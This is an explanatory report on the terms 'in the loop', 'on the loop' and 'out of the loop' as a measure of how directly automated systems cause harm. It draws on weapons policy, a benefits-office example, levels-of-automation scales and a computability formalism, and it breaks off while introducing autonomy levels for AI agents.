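# In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop: human involvement as a measure of how directly a system can cause harm

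## Directness of impact and the origin of the three terms

Automated systems give people varying amounts of control over what happens. A bank's software may flag a suspicious payment and wait for a clerk to release or block it. A missile-defence battery may fire on its own unless the operator calls it off. A spam filter deletes messages with nobody watching. Engineers, soldiers and lawyers describe these arrangements in terms of a loop. A person is *in the loop* if the system's output takes effect only when that person approves it, and *on the loop* if the output takes effect unless that person, as supervisor, stops it. People are *out of the loop* if the output takes effect and nobody can stop it in time.

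The three terms describe a person's role in a system's actions, and it is a separate question how much the harm a system can cause depends on that role. Commentators often rank systems that need human approval as the safest of the three, because a person who must approve each action has a chance to catch a mistake before it does damage.

### Directness of impact

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, define *directness of impact* as the degree to which a system's actions affect the world without mediation or intervention by a human. They equate this with the absence of "a human in the loop".

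Directness is one of four characteristics that these AI researchers associate with increasing agency in algorithmic systems. They use "agency" in a narrow sense that doesn't imply consciousness, and they insist that humans remain responsible. *Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how to do it. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which it acts as if designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. *Long-term planning* is the degree to which it is designed or trained to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions over a long time horizon.

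They use a literature review as an example. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the document. A more agentic system takes only the topic and searches the related work itself, and the user neither needs to choose the relevant papers nor can. Directness rises because the user's choices no longer stand between the search results and the finished review. Underspecification also rises because the user no longer specifies how to do the job. The example shows why it is hard to attribute a harm to directness alone, because in practice the characteristics tend to increase together.

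A system can act directly on the world and still lack agency. Chan and colleagues say that the everyday word "autonomy" corresponds most closely to directness of impact, with some overlap with the other three characteristics of agency. Many factory robots are highly autonomous in this sense because they run for long periods without an operator, but they work only inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. Chan and colleagues conclude that such robots are autonomous but lack agency, and tie the harms they foresee to growing agency rather than to directness alone.

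In Chan and colleagues' definition, the phrase "without a human in the loop" covers both mediation and intervention, which are different jobs. A clerk who must release every payment mediates, because no payment goes out without her decision. An operator with a stop button intervenes, perhaps only once a year. It is unclear how direct a system's impact is when someone watches it constantly and never steps in. Chan and colleagues speak of a degree, which leaves room for a middle value, but they give no unit for measuring it. The three positions are the most common way of grading directness, and they come from a different field.

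### What the loop was

In engineering, a control loop is an arrangement in which a device measures the effect of its own action, compares the result with a target, and corrects the difference. In cruise control, for example, the driver sets a speed, and the device repeatedly measures the car's actual speed and opens the throttle if the car is too slow. Engineers call the loop closed because the throttle changes the speed, which the device then uses to adjust the throttle again. Without cruise control, the driver does the same work by reading the speedometer and pressing the pedal. That driver is a human in the loop in the original sense, a person who carries out part of the control loop.

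For a long time two categories were enough. DiNapoli (2026) recounts in *The End of the Loop* that a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA by M. J. Pedelty roughly divided control systems into closed loops without a human and closed loops containing one. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, wants the Pentagon to drop the loop vocabulary, partly because the same system can be classified differently depending on how the observer defines the process. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the one ahead, is an example. If the process includes setting and cancelling the device, or steering the car, the driver is in the loop. If it includes only the management of speed and distance, the driver who monitors it is on the loop.

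Naming the action before the human's position partly remedies this difficulty. For example, "The car brakes without asking the driver, who can override it" avoids the vagueness of "The driver is in the loop."

### From component to overseer

In *Human Where*, Anderson and Fort (2022) traced the terms through old technical reports, searching the Internet Archive and Google Scholar by hand. The earliest clear printed use of "human in the loop" they found is in a 1958 progress report of the US Naval Research Laboratory. They think people were using the phrase in conversation by the 1940s.

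In 1954, H. P. Birmingham and F. V. Taylor wrote about human operators in fire control, the aiming of weapons at moving targets. An engineer can describe a motor or an amplifier by its transfer function, a mathematical rule relating input to output, but a human operator changes that rule to suit the task. Birmingham and Taylor saw that this adaptability lets a good operator make the most of a badly designed system, but also makes an equation fitted to an operator in one control loop useless for the next. They advised keeping the operator's task as mathematically simple as the job allowed, ideally no harder than what a simple amplifier does, and replacing operators with machines where feasible. If safety required a human monitor anyway, that person could take over a mechanical part's work when they could do it more efficiently.

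The monitor also existed in the 1950s, but as a separate role that Birmingham and Taylor did not mean by "in the loop." The phrase took on the monitoring sense as it spread to more complex computer systems in the early 1960s. Anderson and Fort argue that the terms still carry both ideas, the human as component and the human as overseer, and that these conflict because engineers try to remove components while ethicists want overseers to stay. They see the terms as a measure of how dispensable people are.

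This origin is not a decisive argument against using the terms today, since many words outlive their origins. But it matters for harm that the operator of 1954 performed best when he did something simple and predictable each time a signal arrived. DiNapoli objects that the modern phrase does not distinguish between a person who understands the system's inputs and can shape its outputs, and one who presses "fire" every time a red light comes on. Critics now fear the second kind of operator, who is close to what fire-control engineers wanted.

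"Out of the loop" appeared in print by 1963, when Joseph Shea, a manager of the Apollo moon programme, listed "man out of the loop" among catch phrases already in use and suggested that the matter often came down to semantics. The term has never had a fixed meaning. By 1988 it was military jargon for removing people from a control system entirely. A 2008 paper on ship navigation, cited in Anderson and Fort's survey, applied it to crews who could still take back control. In 2018, researchers on automated driving proposed that it should also cover a driver who is physically controlling the car but not paying attention to the road. That definition depends on the person's attention, while the other uses describe what the system permits.

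"On the loop" was the last of the three terms to appear. Anderson and Fort found "human on the loop" in a 2000 paper about a virtual museum whose visitors handled objects through touch devices, but there it had nothing to do with supervision. They date the monitoring sense to 2011, in work on planning drone missions, but the US Air Force was using it two years earlier. Its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft through 2047 predicted that people would increasingly move from being in the loop to being on it, monitoring the execution of certain decisions and keeping the power to override the machine or change its level of autonomy during a mission. The Air Force replaced the plan with *RPA Vector* in 2014, but by then the phrase had caught on.

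The 2009 Air Force plan used "loop" to mean the OODA loop, the fighter pilot John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Unlike a control loop, which keeps a quantity near a target, Boyd's loop describes how a fighter works through a decision, ideally faster than the enemy. The planners expected machines to complete it in microseconds or less by 2047, and they wanted a single pilot to direct many aircraft. They moved the human from "in" the loop to "on" it to gain speed and save manpower. Nobody had established that supervising a machine was as safe as approving its actions, and the planners left the legal and ethical questions about lethal decisions to political and military leaders.

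Civilian policy then adopted the terms with some changes. In 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence defined a human in the loop as someone capable of intervening in every decision cycle of a system, and a human on the loop as someone who intervenes in the design cycle and monitors the system in operation. It added "human in command" for the ability to oversee the system's overall activity and decide when and how to use it. Because the group's definition of a human in the loop requires only the ability to intervene, it includes a clerk who can reverse any payment block made by software, even if the software never needs her approval.

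"Human in the loop" also has a sense, common in machine learning since the early 1990s, in which people train an algorithm, for instance by labelling the examples it learns from. These people help build the system but do not approve anything it does afterwards. The rest of this report does not use "in the loop" in that sense.

### Two sets of categories for weapons

The familiar three-way division owes much to Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic to argue for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. Two days after its release, the Department of Defense issued a directive on the same subject, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which uses its own terms for three categories. The reissued directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps those categories with small changes of wording. Human Rights Watch's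 *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched the two sets of terms, which correspond only roughly.

| Position | Human Rights Watch | Department of Defense | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The robot selects targets and delivers force only on a human command | *Semi-autonomous*: meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected | The Pentagon asks who selected the target; the machine may still find, track and prioritise candidates and time the shot |
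| On the loop | The robot selects targets and delivers force while an operator, who can override it, oversees | *Operator-supervised autonomous*: operators can intervene and end an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable | The Pentagon sets a deadline for the override |
| Out of the loop | The robot selects targets and delivers force with no human input or interaction | *Autonomous*: once activated, selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator | The Pentagon's category also includes the operator-supervised weapons |

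The Pentagon treats a supervised weapon as a kind of autonomous weapon and draws its main boundary between machines that engage targets a person chose and machines that choose their own. Human Rights Watch starts with three separate classes, but its "fully autonomous" weapons include those with a human formally on the loop whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of it. Both therefore end up with two main groups, but they divide the middle class differently because the Pentagon classifies weapons by what the designers provided for, while Human Rights Watch classifies them by what the supervisor can really do.

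For semi-autonomous weapons, "selected by an operator" has a broad meaning. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock on to a target only after launch. The operator still counts as having selected the target if tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that nothing else is in the seeker's view when it switches on. A human decision comes before the harm, but some of the work of finding the right target happens after that decision. In 2013 Human Rights Watch interpreted the category as covering "types of targets" chosen by an operator. The 2023 glossary rules this out because a specific target group can be a particular formation of tanks but not a particular model of tank.

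These labels affect how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Under the 2023 directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before its first operational use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or vessels against objects such as incoming munitions, and autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to such targets. The Pentagon's rule therefore depends on what the weapon may hit and what kind of force it uses, as well as on the human's position relative to the loop. The directive also excludes mines, which on any ordinary reading go off with no human in a position to stop them.

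The Pentagon's directive does not use the word "loop". Human Rights Watch's 2013 review credited the Pentagon with recognising a basic requirement that a human be "in the loop" for lethal force, but the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The review complained that this standard is looser because nobody had said what level is appropriate. It is unclear, for example, whether one operator managing a dozen supervised weapons would be enough. Human Rights Watch has since put less weight on the loop itself. Its *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defined fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without meaningful human control, a standard concerned with whether a human has the understanding, time and power to determine the outcome. *A Hazard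 to Human Rights* (2025), also from Human Rights Watch, defines them as weapons that act on sensor processing rather than human inputs.

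## What separates approving, supervising and being absent

Imagine a benefits office that pays several thousand people every Friday. Its software compares each claim with bank and employment records and flags the claims it classifies as fraudulent. When the software is wrong and the payment stops, someone entitled to the money can't pay the rent.

The office can connect this software to its payments in three ways. With a caseworker in the loop, the software sends each flagged claim to her queue, and payments continue until she confirms the stop. With the caseworker on the loop, the software schedules the stop for Friday and lists it on her screen, where she can cancel it until the payments run. With everyone out of the loop, the software stops the payment during Friday's run, and the office learns about the case when the claimant calls.

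Suppose the caseworker sits at her desk all week and does nothing about one claimant. If she is in the loop, the claimant gets paid. If she is on the loop, the payment stops, although she could have cancelled the stop. If she is out of the loop, the payment stops and she could not have prevented it. This do-nothing test depends on whether the action takes effect without the human and, if it does, whether the human could have stopped it in time.

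Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw the line in nearly the same place, by asking whether the process produces its decision when nobody outside it intervenes. They compare the approving human to a gate and the supervising human to a switch.

Airline pilots make the same distinction between "management-by-consent", where the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees, and "management-by-exception", where it can start actions by itself. The 206 pilots surveyed in *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred consent, and most often gave control as their reason. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was less critical. Of those surveyed, 78.2% said that automation had surprised them at some point, which matters for supervision because a pilot has to notice an action before cancelling it.

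The test does not measure how well the human does the job. A caseworker who confirms every stop without reading the file is still in the loop, because the stop waits for her click. Baum and Laux accept this result for any mandatory sign-off, however routine. The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price also accept it in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). Their definition deliberately includes people who cannot do what regulators want of them, because laws regularly put people into automated processes without making sure they can do their job, and a stricter definition would exclude them. Reviewers who approve nearly everything are a serious problem for the scale, and a later section deals with them.

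### Naming the action

Like the driver with adaptive cruise control, the caseworker can be in the loop for one action and out of it for another. If her office requires her approval to stop a payment but not to continue one, payments that the software doesn't flag go out without human review. Her approval then protects claimants from false accusations but doesn't catch fraud that the software misses.

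Baum and Laux describe a self-driving car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. During a single journey, the driver is in the loop for lane changes, on the loop for the route, and out of the loop for emergency braking.

### Harder arrangements

Suppose the office's software asks a caseworker to approve each stop but treats 48 hours of silence as consent. She is then on the loop, even though the screen still shows a button marked "Approve" and the office may still tell the public that a caseworker approves every stop. If the request lapsed after 48 hours and the payment continued, she would be in the loop. Baum and Laux find the same boundary in a well-known scale of automation, where the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at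 level 6 gives the human a limited time to veto it. If nobody works on weekends, the office is out of the loop for everything the software flags on Friday evening, because the 48 hours run out before anyone returns.

One click that approves 500 stops is harder to classify. The caseworker is in the loop by definition, because no payment stops unless she clicks. But once she clicks, each claimant's payment stops unless she has taken that case off the list, so for any single claimant her approval works like supervision. If the software doesn't let her remove individual cases, she can protect one claimant only by refusing the other 499 stops as well.

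Baum and Laux discuss decisions that an organisation reviews in a batch before releasing them, and they treat the reviewer as a supervisor who works with a delay. This is hard to reconcile with their own rule that a required sign-off is a gate. The reviewer is in the loop if the decisions wait for her approval, and on the loop if they go out automatically when the review period ends.

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), instead considers whether a person gave the decision proper thought. One case in its *Meaningful human involvement* concerns a manager using recruitment software who has access to every candidate's answers but only glances at the ones with a "red" score before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although she clicked on each, but accepts that other candidates in the same hiring round may get proper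 human consideration. The do-nothing test puts the manager in the loop for all of them, because it depends only on whether her click was necessary.

An office might also approve a rule once and apply it for a year. Suppose a manager approves a rule in January that stops payment whenever two claims use the same bank account, and in June a couple with a joint account lose their money. The manager was in the loop for adopting the rule, because it could not have run without her approval. Everyone was out of the loop for the stop in June, because nobody had to agree to it and nobody saw it in time. Baum and Laux would call the manager's role "anticipatory" supervision if she can inspect the results and revise the rule. They concede that this kind of control acts on the process and cannot change an individual decision. Since the harm falls on individual claimants, "out of the loop" describes the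 stop better.

One could reasonably object that the bank-account rule is so definite that the manager decided the June case in January. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) leans this way for simple rules. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, it excludes systems that only apply rules a human has already set, such as accepting or declining payment cards by type. By contrast, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* classes decisions as solely automated when a system profiles people to work out their benefit entitlement. The distinction is sensible because a manager can work out who the bank-account rule will affect before approving it, but usually can't do this for a statistical fraud model. However, it concerns how much she decided in advance, and in both cases nobody can help the couple in June before they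 lose a payment.

An office that checks only a sample of cases can be both in and out of the loop in the same week. Suppose the software flags 1,000 payments, 100 of them wrongly, and before Friday the caseworker has to decide on 50 picked at random. She is in the loop for those 50, and the office is out of the loop for the other 950. On average she will see five of the wrong stops, and the other 95 will take effect. She will almost certainly discover that the software has a problem, because the chance that her 50 cases include no wrong stop is about half a percent. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a faulty system, but it does very little for a claimant whose case is not in the sample.

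The office could instead hold back all 1,000 stops until she has checked the sample and released the rest, which would put her in the loop for every stop. If she checks the sample only after Friday, the office is out of the loop for all of them, and her findings can only improve later decisions. Baum and Laux call this "asynchronous" supervision and still count it as on the loop. The definition used here is narrower because it requires the supervisor to be able to stop the action.

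The office was still out of the loop when it withheld June's payment, even if a caseworker later reads the file on appeal and pays the money back. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* makes the same distinction in law. "Human intervention" there means a review after a solely automated decision, by a person with the power to change the outcome. The regulator warns organisations not to confuse this with "human involvement" in making the decision. An appeal can still prevent later harm. If the claimant wins in late June, the reviewer has stopped the software from withholding July's payment.

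The office is instead on the loop if it writes to claimants two weeks beforehand and a caseworker reviews any objections before the money stops. Payments then end unless the claimant successfully objects, which depends on the claimant opening the letter. Crootof and colleagues say that review before a decision takes effect arguably makes this a human-in-the-loop system, but they deliberately define "in the loop" to include people whom others would describe as on it.

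Lastly, the office might install a cancel button but assign nobody to watch the screen. In a loose sense somebody could still prevent a payment, since anyone walking past could press the button. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of loop language, notes that "on the loop" usually means a human could intervene but isn't required to, and "could" is vague enough to cover an unattended screen. But being on the loop requires a supervising human, so this office is out of the loop. Human Rights Watch reached a similar conclusion about weapons whose operators supervise them only nominally.

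A caseworker who is on duty but looking at her phone is still on the loop, though she is doing the job badly. Baum and Laux point out that a supervisor who watches a decision and deliberately leaves it alone has no effect on that decision, but she still matters because she would have prevented a defective one. When the desk is empty, nobody is in that position. A practical test is to imagine that the next stop is obviously wrong and ask whether anyone's duties would bring it to their attention before Friday. The section on overrides discusses whether that person would then succeed in preventing it.

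### The human as an oracle

The do-nothing test shows what happens without the human, but little about what the human can contribute. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) classifies arrangements by that contribution, using tools from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve.

A machine that follows fixed instructions cannot answer some questions, so mathematicians imagine connecting it to an *oracle*. At certain steps the machine writes a question on a tape, the oracle replaces the question with an answer, and the machine continues. The theory does not specify how the oracle finds the answer. Chiodo and colleagues treat the software as the machine and the human as the oracle. The developer decides when questions arise and what the software does with the answers, and the human supplies the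 answers. Chiodo and colleagues also count interventions that the software did not ask for, such as a caseworker interrupting it.

The human is called an "oracle" but may be wrong or tired, or may change her mind, and several people may share the role. In one study, radiologists' judgements of prostate scans became more pessimistic later in the day. The model requires only that the developer cannot work out the answers beforehand, because otherwise the developer could program them in.

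The next step is to draw every course the software could take as a tree. The tree forks at a question if different answers lead the software to take different courses, and each branch leads to one or more possible outputs. Chiodo and colleagues call a question a *real query* if the tree forks there and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. Suppose the benefits software asks the caseworker whether a claim looks suspicious, runs an extra check if she says yes, and stops the payment whatever she answers. The tree forks, but the query is not real because the payment is stopped on both branches.

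Whether a query is real depends on the whole computation, not only on the query's wording. For example, suppose a machine is trying to guess the sum of two unknown whole numbers. It first asks whether one of the numbers is even. This query is not real, because the total could still be any whole number whatever the answer. It then asks whether the other number is even. This query is real, because the machine can now work out whether the total is odd or even. If the machine had skipped the first query, the second would have ruled out no totals and would not have been real either.

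Chiodo and colleagues also give the human an emergency stop, which she can use in response to any question to halt the machine without output. They don't count halting as a possible output when deciding whether a query is real, and their classification depends heavily on this condition.

In *trivial monitoring*, the software asks the human questions, but none is a real query because she can only let the software finish or halt it, not change its output. Mathematically, the software computes a total function, which assigns an output to every input without anyone's help.

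In *endpoint action*, the software sends the human exactly one real query and then halts, and the human's answer is the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction in mathematics. Reducing one problem to another means solving the first using answers to the second, and in a many-one reduction the machine may make only one query and must output the answer unchanged.

In *involved interaction*, the software sends more than one real query, with no limit on the number set in advance. This corresponds mathematically to a Turing reduction, in which the machine can make any number of queries and work on the answers in between. If the software sends no queries and nobody can interrupt it, humans are out of the loop.

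Chiodo and colleagues illustrate the types with a car route planner. In trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, the planner shows one route, and the driver takes or ignores it. In endpoint action, the planner offers several routes with labels such as "fastest" or "most fuel efficient", and the driver picks one. In involved interaction, the driver might say only that she wants to visit her sibling. The planner asks when she is travelling and then, depending on the answer, when she has to arrive, what she needs to bring and whether anyone is coming along. It may end by proposing a route, or by suggesting the train, a date nearer the sibling's birthday, or staying at home because of the weather.

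A planner that asks a fixed list of questions falls between the types. It looks like involved interaction, but the developer could have replaced the questions with one long menu at the end. Twenty yes-or-no questions would become a menu of more than a million (2^20) options. The two designs are nearly equivalent mathematically, but the menu would be too long for a driver to use. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that people "do not operate like abstract oracles."

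In the benefits office, trivial monitoring means that the caseworker sees "Stop this payment" on a screen and accepts or rejects it. In endpoint action, she reads the evidence and chooses whether to stop the payment, reduce it or ask for more documents. In involved interaction, she might answer an on-screen question about whether the claimant has explained a second address, and her answer would determine whether the software next checked a partner's wages or a landlord's records.

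### Where the two divisions cross

By the do-nothing test, a caseworker who must accept or reject each proposal to stop a payment is in the loop, because the payment continues until she accepts. Chiodo and colleagues class her role as trivial monitoring, since she can only block the software's output. They match trivial monitoring to being on the loop, in the limited sense that the human can only halt the process. They therefore group a caseworker who must approve every stop with one who merely has the option to cancel it. The do-nothing test separates those two, but it groups a caseworker who can only reject a stop with one who decides what happens to the claimant.

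If silence counts as an answer, each of their types can occur with the human either in or on the loop.

| What the caseworker can do | Nothing happens unless she acts | A default takes effect unless she acts |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse the proposed stop | In the loop, trivial monitoring | On the loop, trivial monitoring |
| Choose the outcome: stop, reduce or ask for documents | In the loop, endpoint action | On the loop, endpoint action |
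| Answer a series of questions that steer the inquiry | In the loop, involved interaction | On the loop, involved interaction |

Their classification runs into difficulty when a decision has only two outcomes, because the human's category can then depend on how the output is described. When the caseworker rejects a stop, the claimant gets paid. If the software's output is a stop order, her refusal leaves it with no output, and she is trivially monitoring. If the output is a decision either to pay or to stop, her refusal produces the decision to pay, so her query is real and the same button makes her an endpoint actor. One of their own cases is similar. At the Melbourne Cricket Ground, scanners flagged visitors who might be carrying weapons, and guards then searched them by hand. Chiodo and colleagues call this endpoint action, although the guard's verdict is also a yes or no.

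A related doubt concerns the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. They class the employee at the wheel as a trivial monitor, yet she could brake and steer, which is more than refusing an output. The label fits only because touching the controls switched off the self-driving mode, so her later actions no longer counted as part of the software's computation.

Apart from these borderline cases, their division gives more information about the human's influence. Two caseworkers may each have to approve every stop, but one who can only accept or refuse has much less influence than one who can also halve the payment or send for a missing payslip. The do-nothing test does not capture that difference. Real queries also show the caseworker something about how the software works, since a question about a second address indicates that the address matters.

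Chiodo and colleagues go further and argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety and reliability. Their argument is theoretical, apart from a list of failure modes that grew out of one member's ethics consultations with more than 25 AI startups, and they run no experiment comparing error rates across the types. The number of real queries is also an imperfect measure. They admit that a developer could include pointless questions that still count as real queries, such as the sum of one and one, and that the software could invert the human's answers. They add that many small interactions may change the output very little, and that a long exchange tires people and makes it harder to establish which answer led to a bad result. They regard it as an unavoidable trade-off that a process that is easier to explain makes responsibility harder to assign.

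For judging harm, the do-nothing test has an advantage over their division. Suppose one caseworker must approve each stop and can only accept or refuse, while a colleague supervises stops that happen by default but can change any of them. The colleague has more influence, because she can correct an amount, ask for evidence and handle an unusual family sensibly. But if both are too busy to open their queues for a week, the first caseworker's claimants keep their money and the colleague's lose theirs. The number and kind of real queries show how much a caseworker could do for claimants when she acts, while the do-nothing test shows what happens to them when she doesn't. Chan and colleagues define a system's directness in terms of what happens without human mediation or intervention, so the do-nothing test is the better guide to it.

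Neither division covers what the caseworker knows. Baum and Laux treat this as a separate dimension and ask whether the human could have reached the same judgement without the system. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside her own reading of a case could have, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality display could not. A caseworker who has the claimant's bank statements and letters can disagree with the software for her own reasons. If she has only a fraud score, she has little basis for refusing a stop, whichever position she holds.

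## Whether the three positions form a single scale

Anyone who ranks systems from in the loop to out of the loop treats the three positions as a scale. A scale needs one quantity, positions ordered by that quantity, and a definite thing to measure. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness has all three: the quantity is resistance to scratching, a higher-ranked mineral scratches a lower-ranked one, and the thing measured is a particular mineral. The steps of a scale can be unequal. The difference in hardness between diamond, at 10, and corundum, at 9, is much larger than the difference between corundum and topaz, at 8.

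For one action by one system, the three positions do form a single scale, ordered by how much a human has to contribute before the harm happens. The do-nothing test is based on the same quantity. In the benefits office, a wrongful stop requires an act from a human in the loop (approving it), an omission from a human on the loop (not cancelling it), and nothing from a human out of the loop.

The order holds only for harm caused by the system's actions. If the office is worried about fraud it fails to stop, software that needs a caseworker's approval to stop a claim will stop none if the caseworker does nothing, while software that needs no approval stops the fraudulent claims it detects. The ranking is then reversed, so anyone using it has to decide first which outcome counts as harm. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the positions are. A supervisor with two weeks to cancel an action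 can prevent harm almost as well as someone who must approve it, but a supervisor with two seconds is little better than having no supervisor.

### Where the loop begins and ends

As with adaptive cruise control, a person's position often depends on how broadly one defines the action. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If the lift's task is to travel to the requested floor, nobody has been in the loop since buildings stopped employing lift operators. If the task includes calling the lift and choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. A law requiring a human in the loop of every lift would ban nearly all lifts under the first definition and change nothing under the second.

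Weapons policy has the same problem. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card that the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped to produce, discusses the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, determines that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is in the loop for the launch but out of it for the interception.

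The International Committee of the Red Cross drew the loop narrowly when it proposed that rules on autonomous weapons focus on the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. Crootof and colleagues object that this leaves out the people who build, train and use software that recommends targets, although a recommendation can also get someone killed. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which the training card quotes, draws the loop much more widely by promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Those actions seem to include some of the work of collecting and interpreting warnings.

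Some writers have responded by adding positions. The training card adds three to in, on and out: *over the loop* for someone with strategic oversight but little detailed control, *beside the loop* for a human and a system who work as partners, and *after the loop* for review once the operation has finished. These additions do not lengthen the scale. Someone "after the loop" is out of the loop for the action itself, as a caseworker is when they read the file on appeal. "Beside the loop" describes how the human and the machine share the work, but does not specify whether the machine can act before the human agrees.

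### Ten levels of automation

Engineers had a finer scale long before the current debate. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They wanted to counter the common idea, as Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* recounts, that a system is either automated or not. Other writers have since reworded the levels, and the table below paraphrases the now usual wording, with the matching position for each level.

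| Level | What the computer does | Position of the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the human makes every decision and takes every action | None, since there is no output to approve |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | In the loop |
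| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Out of the loop, unless the human can still stop the effect |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only when its program calls for it | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | Out of the loop |

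Much policy relies on supervision, but it takes up only one of the ten levels. Level 7 is a borderline case. If an underwater arm reports that it has begun to open a valve, and the operator can stop it before anything escapes, the operator is on the loop. If the valve opens instantly, the report comes too late for the operator to intervene.

The ten levels don't follow a single quantity either. From level 2 to level 4, the human has fewer and fewer options to choose from. The default changes between levels 5 and 6, which is the boundary the do-nothing test detects. From level 7 upwards, the levels mostly differ in how much the human learns afterwards. A caseworker who hears about every stop can repay claimants sooner and report a fault in the software. This reduces harm in a different way from a veto, and there is no common unit for comparing the two.

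Even the bottom level varies between versions. In the list on SKYbrary, an aviation-safety site, the human at level 1 does everything. In the revised wording on PetroWiki, a reference site for petroleum engineers, the human does the whole task "except for actual operation by machine". A crane driver who makes every decision but lifts nothing by hand is at level 1 in PetroWiki's version and has no obvious place in SKYbrary's.

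Researchers have also questioned whether a higher or lower level predicts how well people and machines perform. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that performance in a control task was worse when the human and the computer generated options jointly than when either did so alone, so performance did not rise or fall steadily with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning are sceptical of predictions based on the levels in general. They cite Price's 1985 judgement that methods for dividing tasks between people and machines depended on performance data that did not exist and probably never would. A related complaint is that the levels gave designers no guidance. Sheridan replies in his book that he and Verplank never intended them to.

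### Four stages, four ratings

The crane driver is hard to place because a designer can automate either the deciding or the lifting without the other. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each of these four stages can be automated to any degree from low to high, so a system has four ratings. The examples below roughly rate each stage as low, medium or high.

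| System | Gathering information | Analysing it | Choosing an action | Acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits software that needs approval for each stop | High: collects bank and employment records | High: classifies claims as fraudulent or not | Medium: proposes a stop for the caseworker to approve | High: withholds the payment after approval |
| The same software without approval | High | High | High: orders the stop | High |
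| Search engine for a literature review | High: finds papers | Medium: ranks them | Low: the user picks what to read | Low: the user writes the review |
| Underwater arm under direct remote control | Medium: cameras relay pictures that the operator watches | Low | Low | Medium: the arm copies the operator's movements |

The two versions of the benefits software differ at only one stage. Whether a human is in, on or out of the loop depends on what happens between choosing and acting, not on how information is gathered and analyzed. A caseworker can be in the loop while the software determines which records she sees and what they appear to mean. The Red Cross's "critical functions" cover the last two stages, choosing a target and attacking it, whereas the nuclear promise extends to the earlier ones.

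Four ratings also don't produce a single ranking of systems. One system is clearly more automated than another if it rates at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more. Benefits software that acts without a person's approval is more automated than the same software with approval required. But if one system gathers information automatically and leaves the action to a person, while another does the reverse, neither is clearly more automated.

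Most pairs of possible profiles have no clear order. With three grades and four stages there are 3^4 = 81 possible profiles, which form 3,240 pairs. A pair has a clear order only if one profile is at least as high as the other at every stage. For a single stage, six of the nine ordered pairs of grades have the second grade at least as high as the first, so over four stages there are 6^4 = 1,296 such ordered pairs of profiles. Subtracting the 81 in which a profile is paired with itself leaves 1,215, or 37.5% of the 3,240 pairs. The share among actual products may be quite different, because real systems are not spread evenly over the 81 profiles. To rank the pairs that have no clear order, somebody has to decide how much each stage counts, and that depends on the harm in question. For a surveillance system, for example, gathering information may itself be the harm.

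Supervising also involves several jobs. In a text hosted by the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Sheridan lists them as planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. A person counts as on the loop because she can intervene, but knowing when to intervene depends on monitoring and diagnosis, which the organisation may have given to someone else or to another program.

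### When the approver ranks near the top

A recent scale for AI agents seems at first to contradict the three positions. AI agents are systems built on a language model that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without the user's involvement. It names five levels after the user's remaining role, and describes how one agent with the same tools would handle the same research report at each level.

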